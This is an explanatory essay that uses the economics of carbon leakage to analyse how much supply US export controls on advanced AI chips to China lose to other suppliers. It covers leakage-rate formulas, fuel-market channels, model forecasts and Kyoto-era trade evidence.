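# Carbon leakage as a model for leakage from semiconductor export controls

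## Carbon pricing, chip export controls and what leakage means in each

Carbon leakage is a rise in greenhouse gas emissions in one place caused by a climate policy in another. Any unilateral policy can cause it, meaning a policy adopted by one country or by a group of countries too small to cover the whole market. If a country charges its steelmakers for their emissions and its neighbour does not, some orders may move to the neighbour's mills, along with the emissions from filling them. Economists have modelled and measured this effect for more than thirty years because its size determines how much a country achieves by acting alone.

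US restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China raise a similar worry. Washington can stop American firms from selling, but it has less control over foreign suppliers and China's own chip industry, and any replacements they supply weaken the restriction. A carbon price and an export control work by different means and towards different ends, so "leakage" needs its own definition in each case before any finding about one can be applied to the other.

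### Carbon prices and emissions trading

A carbon price is a charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide a firm emits. A government can impose it as a tax, setting the price and letting firms decide how much to emit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) classes such charges as Pigouvian taxes, the economists' term for taxes on transactions that harm third parties.

In an emissions trading system, the government caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap. Each firm must hold a permit for every tonne it emits, and firms can trade permits. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for €20 and another only for €80. At a permit price of €50, the first gains by making the cut and selling its permit, and the second gains by buying that permit instead of cutting. Total emissions stay at the cap, and the cut is made where it is cheapest.

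The European Union launched its emissions trading system in 2005. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, recounts that regulators at first issued too many permits, the price crashed, and they later tightened the cap. It puts the fall in covered emissions at roughly 47%, which includes reductions from any cause but not changes in emissions outside the system.

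Concern about leakage has shaped the design of carbon permit systems from early on. Many governments give permits away instead of auctioning them, and Bornstein and Bedi explain this as a guard against leakage, since a firm that receives free permits has less reason to leave for a country with laxer rules. They describe two common formulas. Under "grandfathering", a firm's allocation A is a fraction γ of its historical emissions H, so A = γ × H, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a plant that used to emit 1,000 tonnes gets 900 permits, and the regulator lowers the allocation over time. "Benchmarking" ties the allocation to current output, using a standard for emissions per unit, such as per tonne of steel. A firm that produces more at home then receives more permits, which reduces its incentive to produce elsewhere. Regulators can also apply an "assistance factor" above 1 to firms they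 consider likely to move.

Both works apply the permit idea to computing. Christoph proposes tradable permits for the largest AI training runs, and developers that show stronger safeguards would need fewer of them. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system that rewards AI companies for using less computation. Neither work deals with leakage from export controls.

### The carbon leakage rate

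Economists express carbon leakage as a rate:

carbon leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the regulated area ÷ cut in emissions inside it

The cut at home and the rise abroad are both changes that the policy causes. If a country cuts 100 tonnes at home and emissions abroad rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%, and the world emits 80 tonnes less than it would have without the policy. More generally, the global cut equals the home cut multiplied by one minus the leakage rate.

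The leakage rate can be negative or exceed 100%. Suppose a policy cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes. If it also lowers emissions abroad by 10 tonnes, perhaps because cleaner technology spreads, the rate is −10% and global emissions fall by 110 tonnes. If production instead moves to much dirtier plants and emissions abroad rise by 120 tonnes, the rate is 120% and the policy has increased global emissions by 20 tonnes.

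No statistical office can observe either quantity directly, because leakage is measured against what emissions would have been without the policy. If emissions abroad rise by 500 tonnes and ordinary economic growth accounts for 480 of them, only the remaining 20 count towards leakage.

### What the United States restricts, and why

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods firms need a licence to export. Its policy for reviewing licence applications matters as much as the licence requirement. An applicant should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" the agency weighs each application on its facts.

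Semiconductor export controls cover advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and the equipment used to make them. If China could freely buy the equipment, a ban on chips would mostly encourage it to make them at home. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the official aim as limiting Beijing's ability both to buy and to make high-end chips that are critical for military advantage. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a broader account, describing a long effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI models, whether their use is military or civilian.

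The Foreign Direct Product Rule also applies US export controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology or equipment. The version for advanced computing chips has worldwide scope, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence.

### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The current export controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items, along with transactions that support supercomputers or chip manufacturing in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened these restrictions a year later, as part of a package meant to close loopholes in the original. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control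 Rules* (2024) announced the April 2024 revision of that package. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some AI models. Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took a year and a half to appear.

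Meanwhile, policy on direct sales to China loosened. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and slower chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and fall under a limit on memory bandwidth. TPP combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations.

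Under the new policy, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from them. Its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips. The agency justified the policy by citing the security benefits of US leadership in AI, and expected about 100 more licence applications a year. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese firm could have a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

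Under the new policy, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. By its earnings call on 17 November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping them, and its forecast included no further licensed Hopper sales.

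Offshore data centres were the other open question. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the recipient is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The guidance also let bona fide data centres keep using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

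Export controls covered buying a chip but not renting time on one remotely. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export. A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent time on the same chip in a third country, meaning one that neither imposes the control nor is its target. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the long delay in replacing the AI Diffusion Rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

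The Commerce Department released a rule against this practice in mid-November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has these main terms:

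- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites. About 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 would reach it.
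- Data centres that already supply such companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
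- Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, fall outside the data centre requirement.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

The text of the rule ties its effective date to publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published on 19 November. Press accounts differ on when the rule took effect. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 November, says it took effect immediately. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding now, but BIS can still amend it after a comment period that runs to 19 January 2027.

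### The chip leakage rate

The chip leakage rate is the share of the supply denied to the target country that it obtains from another source *because of the control*. The target country is the one to which the control denies goods, here mainly China. As a formula:

chip leakage rate = replacement supply that the control causes ÷ supply that the control denies

Suppose American controls keep 100 units of computing capacity out of China in one year, and that year China gets 50 units from its own factories and from foreign suppliers. Chinese chipmakers would have sold some chips at home under any American policy. If China would have gotten 30 of the 50 units anyway, the controls caused only 20, and the leakage rate is 20% rather than 50%. Counting everything China obtains as leakage would make almost any control look futile, as counting all growth in foreign emissions would for almost any carbon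 tax.

The denominator, the amount of supply denied, needs equal care. The United States licensed the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, so they were not leakage and they reduced the amount denied. The halt in November is harder to classify because it depends on why the sales stopped. Sales that lapse because a licence condition is too costly count as denied supply, but those that lapse because the buyer has lost interest or the buyer's own government discourages the purchase do not.

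Money is a poor unit for measuring chip leakage, because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing from different suppliers. Total processing performance is better, though it leaves out memory and software quality. It can also include rented capacity. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia because it cannot import them, it has found replacement supply even though no chip has crossed China's border. A chip that goes to Malaysia and serves Malaysian customers is not leakage. In this respect the chip leakage rate is narrower than the carbon rate, which counts an extra tonne of emissions from anywhere outside the regulated area.

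As with carbon, the leakage rate can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. It is negative if a control leads other suppliers to hold back too, or if a lack of equipment lowers the output of Chinese factories by more than other sources add. It exceeds 100% if the control prompts so much new production that China ends up with more computing capacity than it would have had without the control. Because a new chip factory takes years to build, leakage in the first year may be a poor guide to leakage in the tenth.

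The chip leakage rate does not count efficiency gains, even those the controls prompt, because getting more out of each chip is not replacement supply. Bornstein and Bedi argue that scarce chips pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, and they point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models matched leading ones at a fraction of the computing cost. A control could therefore have a low leakage rate and still slow Chinese AI development by less than one would expect from the number of missing chips.

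## How emissions leak: the channels and the arithmetic

Most carbon leakage works through prices. A climate policy changes what fuel or steel costs, and firms and households outside the regulated area respond. The theory goes back to 1975, when the economist James Markusen modelled two countries trading two goods. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, credits him with showing that one country's environmental policy changes world prices, which in turn change consumption and pollution abroad.

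In 1991 Michael Hoel described how government decisions can cause leakage. In his model, as summarised by Cameron and Baudry (2022) in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, two countries each pay for their own emission cuts, but both benefit from the total. If one cuts alone, the other can save money by cutting less, which cancels some or all of the first country's effort.

Felder and Rutherford (1993), in *Unilateral CO2 Reductions and Carbon Leakage*, simulated six world regions from 1990 to 2100, with only the rich industrial countries of the OECD cutting emissions. Production of basic materials grew in the regions without emission limits. Lower OECD oil imports also pushed down the world oil price, so the unregulated regions used more energy per unit of output. Later work kept these two channels and added others. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions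 trading systems*, distinguish five: competitiveness, energy prices, technology, income, and "internal" leakage within a partly regulated economy.

### Competitiveness: lost sales and lost investment

Suppose a steel mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and starts paying €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Its costs rise by €100 per tonne of steel. If its steel used to be €40 per tonne cheaper than a foreign mill's, it is now €60 more expensive, and some customers will switch.

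*Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage* (Görlach and Zelljadt, 2018) divides leakage into two stages. At first, production moves between existing plants, so leakage cannot exceed the spare capacity abroad. Later, firms close plants at home or build new ones elsewhere, which the paper calls investment leakage, and that limit no longer applies. Carbon costs can also hurt a firm that emits nothing itself. If power stations pass on their carbon costs, a factory that uses a lot of electricity pays more for it.

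Investment leakage may rise in jumps. In a 1993 model by Markusen, Edward Morey and Nancy Olewiler, a firm relocates once the burden of regulation exceeds the fixed cost of moving. Cameron and Baudry note that many firms may then leave at once. A carbon price could therefore cause little relocation for years and a lot after one further increase, so low leakage at a low price is weak evidence that leakage would stay low at a high price.

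The size of the competitiveness channel depends heavily on how readily buyers switch between the same product from different countries, which economists measure with the "Armington elasticity". If buyers see foreign and domestic cement as nearly the same, a small cost difference moves a lot of production. The channel shrinks as more countries act together, because fewer unregulated rivals remain. Economies of scale can increase leakage. Cameron and Baudry describe a model by Mustafa Babiker in which foreign and domestic goods are perfect substitutes, relocated plants gain from operating at larger scale, and leakage exceeds 100%.

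Leakage through this channel is nearly always positive, since production that leaves a regulated country usually causes some emissions where it arrives. The amount depends on how clean the receiving plants are. When a tonne of steel production moves to a cleaner mill, emissions rise less abroad than they fall at home.

### Energy prices: cheaper fuel for everyone else

Leakage can occur even if no factory loses an order. Suppose a country cuts its coal use by 100 million tonnes. The world market then has too much coal at the old price, so the price falls. Other countries burn more coal and mines dig less until the surplus is gone.

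Say that each $1 fall in the price leads other countries to burn 2 million tonnes more and mines to dig 3 million tonnes less. A fall of $20 then clears the market. Other countries burn an extra 40 million tonnes, mines produce 60 million tonnes less, and the leakage rate is 40%. In general:

leakage rate = slope of others' demand ÷ (slope of others' demand + slope of supply)

A slope here is the number of tonnes by which demand or supply changes when the price moves by one dollar, written as a positive number. Harstad derives the same expression by setting world supply equal to world demand. In his version, the coalition of countries with a climate policy also fixes its own fuel production, so the only supply in the formula is that of countries outside the coalition.

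If mines cannot reduce their output, the slope of supply is zero and leakage is 100%, because someone will still burn all the coal. If mines cut back readily, the price hardly falls and leakage is small. Cameron and Baudry report that the responsiveness of fuel supply affects modelled leakage through energy prices far more than any other factor.

The formula also implies that small coalitions leak more, because slopes grow with market size. If supply and demand elasticities are equal in size everywhere, a country with 10% of world consumption faces leakage of 47% (90 ÷ 190), while a coalition with 60% faces 29% (40 ÷ 140).

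Cameron and Baudry cite work by Arroyo-Currás and colleagues, who argue that unregulated countries will burn only so much extra fuel, because their demand eventually saturates and users can substitute one fuel for another only up to a point. But governments have few tools against this channel. Free permits and border charges protect domestic firms from foreign competitors, but neither stops the world price of fuel from falling.

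### Technology: how leakage can turn negative

A carbon price also gives firms a reason to develop cleaner methods. This can reduce emissions in countries without a carbon price too, but only if the policy leads to new methods, those methods spread to these countries, and firms there cut emissions by using them.

Corrado Di Maria and Edwin van der Werf modelled this in 2008 by comparing two versions of a two-country world. In one, technical progress had no particular direction, and in the other the carbon policy steered inventors towards clean technology. Leakage was much lower in the second, but they assumed that inventions spread abroad instantly and at no cost. Reyer Gerlagh and Onno Kuik tested the idea in 2014 with a general equilibrium model, which simulates the whole economy and adjusts prices until all markets balance. When carbon-based energy became expensive, firms in the model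 invested in ways to use less of it. Leakage could turn negative even when technology spread only moderately between countries.

The evidence for the first step is good. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared firms inside the EU emissions trading system with similar firms outside it, and found that regulated firms began patenting more low-carbon inventions when the system started in 2005. Calel later estimated the increase in low-carbon patenting and research at 20–30% for British firms. But innovation at home does not guarantee lower emissions. A study that Cameron and Baudry cite found that firms in the EU system cut emissions per unit of output but raised total emissions by producing more.

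Diffusion is weaker. According to Cameron and Baudry, only 22% of the green patents that inventors in OECD countries extended abroad went to countries outside the OECD, and three quarters of those went to China. Some of those transfers mattered a great deal, such as the German technology that helped China build its solar panel industry. Cameron and Baudry found no studies of the last step, whether transferred technology lowers emissions in the countries that receive it. Negative leakage is therefore well founded in theory, but researchers have not yet traced it from the original policy to a fall in emissions abroad.

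Mehling (2023) explains in *Supply-Side Crediting to Manage Climate Policy Spillover Effects* that cost is decisive for leakage because firms adopt a clean technology once it is as cheap as the dirty one, whether or not their government has a climate policy. A difference in carbon prices then gives them little reason to move.

Scarcity of an import can steer invention in the same way. According to research summarised in National Affairs' *Trading feedback*, limits on rare earth supplies prompt innovation among users of those metals. But the effect on leakage may be the opposite. Clean technology that spreads abroad reduces demand for fossil fuel, whereas an export control gives the target country a reason to invent substitutes for what it can no longer buy.

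### Income, and gaps inside the regulated economy

The income channel arises because changes in trade and fuel prices make some countries richer and others poorer, which can change how much they consume and emit. A country that imports oil gains when the price falls, and its people may spend part of the gain on things that cause emissions. An oil exporter loses and may consume less. Economists disagree even about the sign of the net effect. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that argue it can reduce emissions abroad and one that finds it increases them. The effect is hard to isolate because it arises indirectly through the competitiveness, energy-price and technology channels.

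*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2004) shows that the response can be very different from Hoel's. In its model, emission cuts by rich countries can lead poorer countries with no emission limits to cut their own emissions out of self-interest, but only if the countries trade.

Leakage can also occur within the regulated area. If a permit system covers only plants above a certain size, production can shift to smaller ones that may pollute more. Chen and colleagues describe studies that find this effect. They also cite a study of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit system for power stations in the north-eastern United States. That study found that higher electricity prices can lead firms and households to burn fuel themselves instead.

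*Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives an example with 100% leakage. Suppose the Netherlands adds its own carbon price on power stations, and Dutch emissions fall by one tonne. The country replaces the missing electricity with imports from neighbours, whose power stations emit one tonne more, so total emissions are unchanged. Leakage can be this high because imported electricity is a near-perfect substitute for domestic electricity, and the cables to carry it already exist.

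Partial coverage can also reduce emissions from unregulated firms. Regulated firms may hire workers and raise capital to cut their emissions, leaving less of both for unregulated firms, which may then produce and emit less. Economists call this the "abatement resource effect". Niven Winchester and Sebastian Rausch argue that it depends on the elasticity of fossil fuel supply. If supply responds little to price, fuel becomes much cheaper when regulated firms use less of it, and unregulated firms have more reason to burn it.

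### When a country cuts supply instead of demand

Carbon prices and fuel economy standards reduce the use of fossil fuel, while supply-side policies restrict its extraction or sale, through measures such as closing coal mines, ending leases of land to oil companies or banning exports. Supply-side policies also leak, but through other producers, who find it profitable to produce more when the restriction raises the price.

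Prest (2022) points out in *Partners, Not Rivals* that people often raise leakage as an objection to supply-side policies but forget it when they discuss demand-side ones. Leakage from the two kinds of policy is symmetrical and can cancel out. If a country cuts its production and consumption by the same number of barrels, the world price does not move, so neither foreign producers nor foreign consumers have a reason to change what they do.

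The arithmetic for a supply cut resembles that for a demand cut. When a country withdraws one unit, buyers are one unit short at the old price. The price rises until extra output from rivals and lower consumption together close the gap. The share that rivals fill is:

leakage rate = slope of rivals' supply ÷ (slope of rivals' supply + slope of demand)

A slope equals an elasticity multiplied by a quantity and divided by the price. The price appears in every term and drops out, which leaves

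L = e_s·S / (e_s·S + |e_d|·D)

where S is the supply of rivals, D is total demand, e_s is the elasticity of rivals' supply and |e_d| is the size of the elasticity of demand.

Suppose rivals supply 30 units in a market of 100, e_s is 0.5 and |e_d| is 1. If the price rises by 1%, rivals produce 0.5% more, or 0.15 units, and buyers purchase 1% less, or 1 unit. A 1% price rise therefore closes a gap of 1.15 units between supply and demand. If the country withdraws one unit, the price has to rise by about 0.87%, and rivals supply an extra 0.13 units, so the leakage rate is 13%. The table shows how this rate changes with the market.

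| Rivals' share of supply | Supply elasticity of rivals | Size of demand elasticity | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 13% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 1 | 26% |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 58% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 64% |

Moving from a 30% market share to 70% doubles leakage, but leakage rises by more than that when rivals can expand easily. The last row shows that buyers matter just as much. If they won't go without, they bid up the price until somebody supplies them, so leakage is high even though rivals find it hard to expand.

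Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive a version of this formula for a single oil field that its owner retires. One field is a tiny part of the world market, so nearly all supply counts as rival supply, and leakage is about 50% when supply and demand are equally elastic. They use the formula to reject a claim often made by supporters of American drilling, that other producers replace every barrel the United States leaves in the ground. Full replacement would require either buyers who ignore the price or producers who can expand without limit at constant cost.

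The elasticities should be long-run ones because neither drivers nor oil companies can change much within a few months, and estimates for such short periods are often indistinguishable from zero. Over years, drivers can buy different cars and companies can open new fields. Because both elasticities grow with time, leakage can rise or fall, and it rises if producers adapt more than buyers do.

### Why an export control resembles a ban on coal exports

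A carbon tax discourages buyers, which lowers the price of fuel, and emissions leak through the fuel market when other buyers respond by buying more. An export control restricts sellers instead. When the United States stops its firms from selling chips to China, Chinese buyers face a shortage, and any supplier outside the control can sell them more chips or raise its prices. Because replacement chips come from other producers, as replacement coal does when a country bans coal exports, the formula for a supply cut applies.

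The formula applies directly to chips. D is everything Chinese buyers purchase, measured in computing capacity. S is the part that comes from suppliers outside the control, including China's own manufacturers. L is the chip leakage rate. S includes sales these suppliers would have made without the control, which don't count as leakage.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule moves foreign firms that rely on US technology from S into the restricted group. If that lowered the share of outside suppliers from 70% to 30%, leakage would fall from 26% to 13% with the elasticities in the first two rows of the table. A climate coalition reduces leakage in the same way when it gains a member.

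A ban on exporting coal resembles a chip export control more closely than a ban on mining it does, because the coal is still produced. Coal that a country cannot export becomes cheaper at home, so domestic users burn more of it, which further harms the climate. Extra domestic use of chips is harmless or even welcome under an export control, since the aim is to keep chips from one country and not to reduce the number in the world.

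The comparison with a carbon tax still holds in one respect. Both policies reduce domestic firms' sales, and competitors abroad can use the revenue they gain to grow. The lost sales are a side effect of a carbon tax, whereas an export control works by forbidding sales.

### "Buy coal!"

Harstad proposed a way to cut fuel supply without leakage. In his model, only a coalition of countries cares about emissions. Before anyone sets a climate policy, countries can buy and sell the right to exploit fossil fuel deposits. The coalition's best strategy is to buy certain foreign deposits and leave them in the ground.

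The coalition should buy the foreign deposits that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for $100 a tonne and a deposit costs $95 a tonne to mine, so its owner makes $5 a tonne. If the coalition puts the climate damage from each tonne at $30, any price between about $5 and $30 a tonne leaves both sides better off.

These purchases also change how the seller responds to later price rises. Leakage comes from deposits whose costs are close to the market price, because a small price rise makes them worth opening. Once the coalition owns those deposits, the seller's remaining ones are either cheap enough to mine anyway or too expensive to mine even at a slightly higher price, so e_s in the formula falls to zero. The coalition can then cut its own production without increasing production elsewhere, and it does not need to tax consumption.

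Harstad proves that when no pair of countries can gain from another deal, the outcome is the best possible for the world as a whole. This is surprising, because each deal involves only two countries and can harm others by raising the fuel price. Some useful deals may fail along the way. For example, a country that imports fuel may refuse to sell a deposit because the sale would make its imports more expensive.

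Paying countries to leave fuel in the ground has proved difficult. Mehling cites the failed Yasuní-ITT initiative, which would have compensated Ecuador for leaving oil fields in the Amazon untouched. He favours a voluntary scheme in which owners who permanently close profitable fields earn carbon credits they can sell.

The equivalent for chips would be to pay the suppliers closest to replacing American goods to stay out of the Chinese market. That is harder than buying coal deposits, which can't be moved or created, because a new company can enter the market in place of the one paid to stay out. The target country can also build its own factories, and it may value independence too much to accept payment for not building them.

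### The green paradox

Restrictions can have effects before they begin. Hans-Werner Sinn argued that if owners of oil and coal expect a carbon price to rise every year, they will extract more now because they expect to earn less from their fuel later. The present price falls, people burn more, and a policy meant to cut emissions makes them happen sooner. Economists call this the green paradox, and it is leakage over time rather than between places.

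The argument relies on Harold Hotelling's 1931 model, in which owners hold a fixed stock of a resource and decide when to sell it. In most versions they eventually sell all of it, so a policy can change only the timing. If one owner retires a field under a supply-side policy, the others cannot increase their total output, because they were already going to sell everything. Leakage would be zero in the long run. Prest and colleagues reject that conclusion because Hotelling's model has weak empirical support and cheap alternatives may well leave some fuel in the ground for good.

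The size of the paradox is also in dispute. Curuk and Sen (2018) modelled an oil supplier with market power and applied the model to OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. Such a supplier can adjust its current and future profit margins, so its rate of extraction may barely change. They conclude that leakage over time is probably a minor concern. Few studies examine leakage over time and leakage between countries together. According to *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, most research on leakage uses models that leave out time and looks at policies on fuel consumption.

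Hotelling's reasoning does not carry over to chips, because they are not an exhaustible resource, but anticipation still matters. Sellers who expect to lose a market have a reason to ship early, and buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to stockpile, as Chinese firms did with chipmaking equipment. These early purchases reduce how much a control denies buyers in its first years, although they are not replacement supply from another source.

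### Limits of the formula

The formula is accurate only for small changes. In the first row of the table, withdrawing 1% of the market causes 13% leakage. If the country instead withdrew all of the 70% it supplies, and the elasticities stayed the same, the price would more than double, rivals would raise their output from 30 units to about 45, and leakage would reach 21%. The elasticities may also change as the withdrawal grows. Boeters and Bollen (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*, show that in most general equilibrium models the elasticity of fuel supply falls as a coalition grows larger and more ambitious. The leakage from each further tonne the coalition cuts then rises sharply. Controls on advanced chips are meant to stop most sales rather than trim them, so an estimate based on small price movements could be far off.

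The formula also assumes a single price, but an export control can make the same chip worth more in China than elsewhere. Suppose American chips that can no longer go to China displace a rival's chips in other countries. The rival can send those chips to China without making any more. Its supply *to China* can therefore respond much more strongly than its total production, and the formula should use the former.

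Finally, the formula treats all goods as identical. Prest and colleagues correct for this in oil by weighting each barrel by its emissions. Suppose a retired barrel would have caused 600 kilograms of emissions and replacement barrels cause 450 each. If half the oil is replaced, emissions leakage is 37.5% (0.5 × 450 ÷ 600). Chip counts need a similar correction for quality.

The formula can also miss leakage when buyers switch to a substitute it doesn't cover. If drivers respond to expensive oil by buying electric cars, demand for oil is elastic and the formula gives a low leakage rate, but it leaves out the emissions from generating the electricity. Likewise, if D covers only chips that enter China, a switch to rented chips abroad makes Chinese demand look elastic and leakage look low.

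## How much carbon leaks: forecasts and measurements

Economists estimate carbon leakage in two ways. Some simulate a policy, usually before it starts, and compare the result with a simulation without the policy. Others look for a policy's effects in data on trade, emissions or investment after it has run for several years. The simulations nearly always show leakage. Researchers who work from data have often found no statistically significant leakage, although several recent studies have found some.

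### What the models forecast

In a review of emissions trading systems, Chen and colleagues collected 217 leakage forecasts from 25 simulation studies. The forecast rates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. The mean doesn't describe any particular policy, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying it to other systems.

To see why the forecasts differ so much, they ran a regression, which estimates how one feature of a study affects its result while holding the other features constant. The forecast leakage rate was about 4.7 points lower for each extra 10 percentage points of world emissions that a policy covered. The forecast rate for a coalition with 30% of world emissions would therefore be roughly 9 points lower than for one with 10%.

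Leakage also depends on which countries join. Paroussos, Fragkos and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of carbon leakage through the industry channel*, simulated a climate policy that the EU adopts alone. According to Chen and colleagues, leakage through the competitiveness channel was 28%, and it fell to 3% if China joined. China emits between a quarter and a third of the world's greenhouse gases, so the average relationship would predict a fall of only 12 to 16 points. The simulated fall was 25 points because China's huge market and many energy-intensive industries would otherwise attract most of the displaced production. Boeters and Bollen reached a similar conclusion about fuel-exporting countries and leakage through energy prices.

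General equilibrium models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models. Many of the other models cover only energy or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is likely to be high, and leave out adjustments in the rest of the economy that can reduce it. But two earlier reviews found higher rates in general equilibrium models, so the result may depend on which studies a review includes.

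In the regression, a higher carbon price went with slightly lower leakage, though one might expect the opposite. The size of the emissions target had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that raising the price doesn't increase leakage, because the regression cannot easily isolate the price's effect. In most general equilibrium models, the modeller chooses a target and the model computes the price needed to meet it. That price depends on the size of the coalition and on assumptions about trade, which also affect leakage.

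### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from numbers that modellers must choose before they run a simulation, such as the Armington elasticity between domestic and foreign goods. When modellers raise only this elasticity, leakage goes up. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect across the studies they compared, but few of those studies varied the elasticity. An experiment within one model is also better evidence on this point than a comparison of models that differ in many ways.

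Modellers must also choose an elasticity of fuel supply. In most simulations that include both channels, energy prices cause more leakage than competitiveness does, so this assumption about coal and oil supply can affect the leakage estimate more than anything in the model about steel or cement.

Assumptions about market structure account for the most extreme forecasts. Standard models assume many small competitors. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker 2005) instead assumes that a few large firms with economies of scale make energy-intensive goods. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender 2021) reports that Babiker's leakage rates ranged from 25% to 130%, depending on market structure and on how easily buyers could substitute one country's goods for another's. An earlier survey that Misch and Wingender cite, by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion,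 found rates of only 2% to 41%.

Forecast leakage can be much higher for a single industry than for a whole economy, because much of an economy trades little or emits little. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative leakage rates for EU steel of 25–30% or much higher, unless regulated mills become substantially cleaner. For California's permit system, Justin Caron and colleagues forecast leakage of 45%, mainly because of imported electricity.

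Forecasts can also be wrong because models leave things out. Many models assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out investment leakage. Caron has pointed out that general equilibrium models use elasticities from past trade, and that this keeps their forecasts low. If a large carbon price changed buyers' behavior in unprecedented ways, these models would not capture it.

### Trade after the Kyoto Protocol

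The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was economists' first large test of leakage. It set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the EU, but none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. If climate policy causes leakage, countries with targets should have begun to import more carbon-intensive goods from countries without them.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, tested this with data on 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They used a gravity model, which explains trade between two countries by the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them. They measured trade by the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, including emissions from earlier steps such as generating the electricity, rather than by the goods' value.

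The main difficulty was that countries did not accept targets at random. A country with many green voters might both ratify the protocol and change what it imports. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled separately for every country in every year, which removed anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners equally. They could then test whether a country with a target imported more carbon from partners without one than the general pattern would predict.

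An emissions target raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8% and made those imports about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals and paper, while textiles and wood products seemed unaffected.

The 8% is a change in imports, not a leakage rate. Calculating a leakage rate also requires an estimate of how much emissions fell at home. According to Misch and Wingender, Aichele and Felbermayr later combined the two estimates and arrived at a leakage rate of about 40%.

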